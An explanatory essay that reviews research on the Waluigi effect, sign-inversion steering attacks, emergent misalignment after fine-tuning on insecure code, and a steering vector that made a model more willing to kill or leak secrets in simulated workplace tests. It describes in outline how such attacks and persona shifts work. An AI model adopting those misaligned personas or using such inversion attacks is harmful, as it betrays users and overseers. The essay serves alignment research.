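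In an online essay, Nardo proposed that training a language model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it. The name *Waluigi effect* comes from Nintendo's games, where Waluigi is the spiteful counterpart of the good-natured Luigi. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a commentary, recaps Nardo's main reasons:

- Stories with a hero often have a villain with the reverse traits.
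- Rules suggest rule-breaking. A forum banner that forbids a topic is a sign that people there want to discuss it.
- A character takes a lot of specifying, but its opposite then costs little extra, because the traits stay the same and only their signs change.

Nardo's example is a character called Bob who claims to hate croissants. He may be sincere, or he may secretly favor croissants and be lying to placate dangerous people. Both readings fit the text so far, so a model has to give each some probability.

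The last reason can be stated mathematically. Specifying a character X takes −log₂ P(X) bits, where P(X) is the probability that the model gives to X. If the croissant loyalist has a probability of one in a million, specifying the loyalist takes about 20 bits. If one in eight characters who talk like Bob is a loyalist, it takes only 3 bits once Bob has spoken.

As the commentary points out, this leaves out the effort of dislodging the trained character. If that takes 25 bits of persuasion, the total is 28 bits, and training has made the opposite harder to reach. Most properties also probably lack an exact opposite, according to the commentary. The opposite of a Christian preacher could be a Satanist, an atheist or a nihilist, and "speaks English" has no obvious opposite. Simple traits such as kindness should hardly show the effect, since a model has already learned both "kind" and "unkind"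 from its training text.

Training also penalises most pretenders. If a pretender behaves badly in one reply out of ten, 50 good replies reduce its odds relative to a sincere character by a factor of about 200. The worry therefore applies mainly to characters that behave well throughout training but badly in response to a cue that training never included.

### The argument from a shared axis

*The AI Alignment Paradox* (2024), an opinion piece, presents the geometric version. It argues that a sharper sense of good and bad makes a model more vulnerable to "sign-inversion" attacks, because once training has isolated that contrast, an attacker can reverse it without changing the rest of the model's behaviour. In its example, a model could give a pro-Putin, neutral or anti-Putin answer to the same question. The activation before the pro-Putin answer is roughly the neutral activation plus a constant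 vector, and the activation before the anti-Putin answer is roughly the neutral activation minus that vector. The piece cites steering experiments by others but reports no measurements of its own.

The argument has these steps:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model represents the value as a signed axis | Partial for sentiment, missing for harm |
| Training towards the value strengthens the axis, or makes more behaviour depend on it | Mostly assumed |
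| Changing the sign then produces the opposite value | Some, for vectors built from both poles, but subtraction often only removes a trait |

The middle step is the weakest. The valence axis that Hollowell found existed without assistant training. The value vectors of Abootorabi and colleagues matched Schwartz's circle less well after such training than before, so training had, if anything, blurred the oppositions between values.

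A stronger axis is not always easier to reverse. Suppose honest replies average +1 on some axis and dishonest ones average −1. Training that reduces the scatter around these averages gives an attacker a cleaner vector. But if training moves the honest average to +5, the attacker has to subtract 6 instead of 2, and large changes to the activations tend to produce garbled text.

The danger also depends on what an attacker can change. Someone who can edit activations can choose any direction and any strength. But this requires access to the model's weights, and anyone with the weights could retrain the model instead. A shared axis may therefore make an attack more convenient without adding much to what the attacker could already do.

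Someone who can only write prompts has much less control over the activations, but may not need the axis. Zhong and Li's compliant persona nearly eliminated Llama's refusals, although its direction was far from opposite to the refusal direction. *Safety Paradox* (2026) reports that stronger safety awareness can make models easier to exploit, which would support the paradox but not show that a signed axis is responsible. *The AI Alignment Paradox* also describes an attack that doesn't depend on any axis in the chatbot, because a second model rewrites the chatbot's finished answers.

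### A formal model without opposite directions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, derive a version of the Waluigi effect from probabilities alone. They treat a model as a combination of subagents, each of which is a probability distribution Pᵢ over possible outputs o. The model's own distribution is proportional to

P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ,

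where the weights β are not negative and sum to 1. The *profile* vᵢ of a subagent is log Pᵢ(o) minus its average over the model's outputs, so it is positive for the outputs that the subagent particularly favours. Two subagents are *anti-aligned* if the inner product of their profiles, weighted by the model's probabilities, is negative. "Waluigi" therefore doesn't have to be the exact reverse of "Luigi", and a cosine of −0.1 would do. The profiles also describe outputs and not activations, so the theorem could hold in a model with no signed axis.

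The theorem assumes that Luigi's weight rises by δ, that all the weight changes sum to zero, and that the model's log-probabilities change by at most ε in total. For small changes, the shift in log-probabilities is the sum of each weight change times the matching profile. Its inner product with Luigi's profile v_L can't exceed ε|v_L|, which gives

δ|v_L|² + Σ Δβᵢ (vᵢ · v_L) ≤ ε|v_L|,

where the sum covers the other subagents. If ε is less than δ|v_L|, the sum has to be negative. Something must offset Luigi's gain, and it can be either an anti-aligned subagent that gains weight or an aligned one that loses it.

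Both possibilities appear in an invented example where Luigi's profile is (1, 0), another helpful character's is (0.8, 0.6), Waluigi's is (−0.8, 0.6) and a neutral character's is (0, 0).

| Weight changes | Shift in log-probabilities | Size of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Luigi +0.1, neutral −0.1 | (0.10, 0) | 0.10 |
| Luigi +0.1, other helper −0.1 | (0.02, −0.06) | 0.06 |
| Luigi +0.1, Waluigi +0.1, neutral −0.2 | (0.02, 0.06) | 0.06 |
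| Luigi +0.1, Waluigi −0.1 | (0.18, −0.06) | 0.19 |

With a limit of 0.07, the model can strengthen Waluigi, but it can equally well exchange one helpful character for another.

Lee and colleagues try to exclude the exchange with a special case that can't occur when ε is less than δ|v_L|. They assume that Waluigi is the only anti-aligned subagent and that no aligned subagent loses weight, and they conclude that Waluigi must gain. But if Luigi gains, no aligned subagent loses weight and the changes sum to zero, then Waluigi must lose weight, as in the last row, and the shift is too large. Their conclusion does follow if neutral subagents, which their definition counts as aligned, can lose weight. The general inequality is sound either way.

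The limit on the total shift matters just as much. Developers often penalise fine-tuning for moving a model far from its starting point, but training that visibly changes behaviour may still go well beyond the limit. Lee and colleagues present the result as a theoretical baseline, and say that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are heuristic names that need not match anything identifiable inside a real model. According to a further, more practical theorem, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad outputs more than reinforcing Luigi alone, for the same small change to the model.

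### Emergent misalignment

Further training can make a model behave badly without anyone choosing a direction. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chatbots on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the chatbots began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to 8 selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the implied intent apparently mattered more than the code. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found misalignment rates of 17% to 35% in four models after training on harmful examples, while misaligned answers were rare after matching training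 on good examples.

Such a broad change from narrow data suggests that many behaviours depend on something shared. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different narrow datasets moved in nearly the same direction. They later argued that the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one.

Nadaf looked for the shared part in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. The model processed the same replies after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The differences in activations gave a small subspace for each of four subjects, and these subspaces overlapped hundreds of times more than random ones would.

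Fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of answers misaligned. Removing the shared subspace from the activations throughout training reduced the rate to zero, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, without any harmful training, raised the rate from zero to 45.4%.

An aligned model evidently already contains most of what it needs to misbehave broadly. Nadaf studied only a model that had already had assistant training, so it is unclear whether alignment created this capacity. The result doesn't establish a signed axis, since removing a subspace deletes both ends of every direction in it. The removal also eliminated the narrow bad advice, so it may have stopped the model from playing any bad character.

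In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven traits while fine-tuning four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed a direction for each trait from opposite instructions and projected the activations onto it at regular intervals. A single pattern, in which harmlessness and helpfulness fell while power-seeking rose, accounted for 78.6% of the variance between runs.

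Other results weaken this apparent evidence that several values reversed at once. Harmless training on school mathematics moved Llama and Gemma in almost the same direction, though less far. Two Llama runs that moved equally far along that direction gave 4.0% and 29.2% misaligned answers. The cosines between desirable and undesirable traits were only −0.20 to −0.45, so reversing one trait direction would account for little of the other. Without a neutral baseline, a falling harmlessness projection could mean weaker harmlessness rather than a wish to harm.

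Some of the change from harmful fine-tuning looks like loss rather than inversion. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reports that harmful fine-tuning suppressed sparse autoencoder latents for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that answers on rating scales moved towards the extremes, and suggests that the model partly loses its ability to keep characters distinct. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, notes that subtracting a misaligned persona's direction suppresses the misbehaviour. This doesn't show that the persona has an opposite on the same axis, because subtracting a unipolar concept, which has no opposite, would also restore normal behaviour.

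The training method may determine which way a model's activations move. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA on insecure code moved activations towards a misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it whatever the data. Nghiem and colleagues found that the two methods agreed closely on harmful data (cosines of at least 0.91), though they used smaller models and different directions.

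Drake and Eberstadt, whom Nadaf cites, report the result most like a geometric Waluigi effect. They steered a 7-billion-parameter model *away* from a misaligned persona while fine-tuning it on harmful data, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They attribute this to the optimiser compensating for the push. If fitting the data requires +3 on the persona axis and steering subtracts 2, training changes the weights to add +5, and the full +5 remains when the steering stops. Conversely, Anthropic found that adding an "evil" vector during training protects a model. However, Drake and Eberstadt ran each condition only once, and they tested a push applied from outside, not ordinary training towards good behaviour.

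### Steering towards an automated grader

If training ties good behaviour to one end of an axis, then reversing an apparently harmless vector could bring out bad behaviour. The 2026 research update *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a possible case. Its vector is the average activation of Qwen3.6-27B on 270 prompts in which a script would grade the answer, minus the average on 270 paired prompts in which a person would.

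Adding this vector made the model more willing to kill someone or leak secrets in simulated workplace tests, more violent in text adventures, and less truthful. Subtracting it mostly had the opposite effects. But the axis did not run simply from good to bad, because adding the vector also made the model less deceptive in the text adventures, and subtracting it seemed to make the model more sycophantic. Neither adding nor subtracting it clearly affected refusals.

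One commenter suggested that Qwen's training had linked "human" to honest and cooperative behaviour, so that the negative of a "human" vector carries the opposite associations. A relevant control experiment used a separate vector for the human grader, with prompts that mentioned no grader as the baseline. Steering towards the human grader reduced misbehaviour in the workplace tests, but steering away from it did not increase misbehaviour. The words that the reversed vector promoted also formed no recognisable theme. The results were less clear in the text adventures, but "human grader" looks unipolar here, and the harm seems to come from the automated grader concept.

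Another commenter noticed that the prompts varied two things at once: who grades the answer, and whether the grade depends on matching a reference answer or on overall quality. Steering with each part separately gave these rates in the workplace tests:

| Vector | Killing: subtracted | Killing: added | Leaking: subtracted | Leaking: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% | 88% | 72% | 88% |
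| Machine or human only | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Correctness or quality only | 56% | 78% | 50% | 92% |
| Random | 66% | 72% | 78% | 62% |

The human part made no difference at this strength, which is further evidence against the first commenter's reading, though it did affect cheating and truthfulness in other tests. At three times the strength, even the random vector gave leaking rates of 94% and 48% depending on its sign, so the workplace figures are noisy. The original vector had a cosine of only 0.02 with a vector for ruthless minus ethical behaviour. Automated grading and harm are connected somehow in this model, but they do not simply lie on one axis.

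### Telling an axis from a story

Opposite characters are common in training text, and this alone might explain the Waluigi effect. *Waluigi effect*, a reference page on the idea, lists the fiction trope "Evil All Along" among the causes. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes a similar explanation for emergent misalignment, in which insecure code fits the malicious characters in the training text better than it fits a competent assistant. A model could learn from stories that heroes turn into villains even if it represents heroes and villains along unrelated directions.

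The explanations are hard to separate in existing models because the concepts most likely to have a signed axis are also the ones that stories often reverse. Researchers could vary these two factors independently by training small models from scratch on artificial stories about pairs of invented traits. In some versions, the two traits would have opposite effects on the same choice, such as how many coins a character gives away, which should encourage a signed axis. In others, each trait would affect a different choice. With either kind of pair, characters would keep their trait to the end in some versions and often turn out to have had the rival trait all along in others. Each trait would appear equally often in every version.

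Researchers would first check the geometry against neutral characters. They would then fine-tune each model towards one trait, and measure how much prompting or retraining it takes to bring out the rival trait before and after, with "neither trait" as a possible outcome. The explanations predict different results:

| Stories | If the signed axis matters | If the stories matter |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice, no reversals | Rival trait becomes easier to elicit | No such change |
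| Different choices, frequent reversals | No such change | Rival trait becomes easier to elicit |

The emergent misalignment experiments lack the essential comparison between models before and after assistant training. They start with a trained assistant, so they show that an assistant can turn bad but not that its earlier training made this easier.
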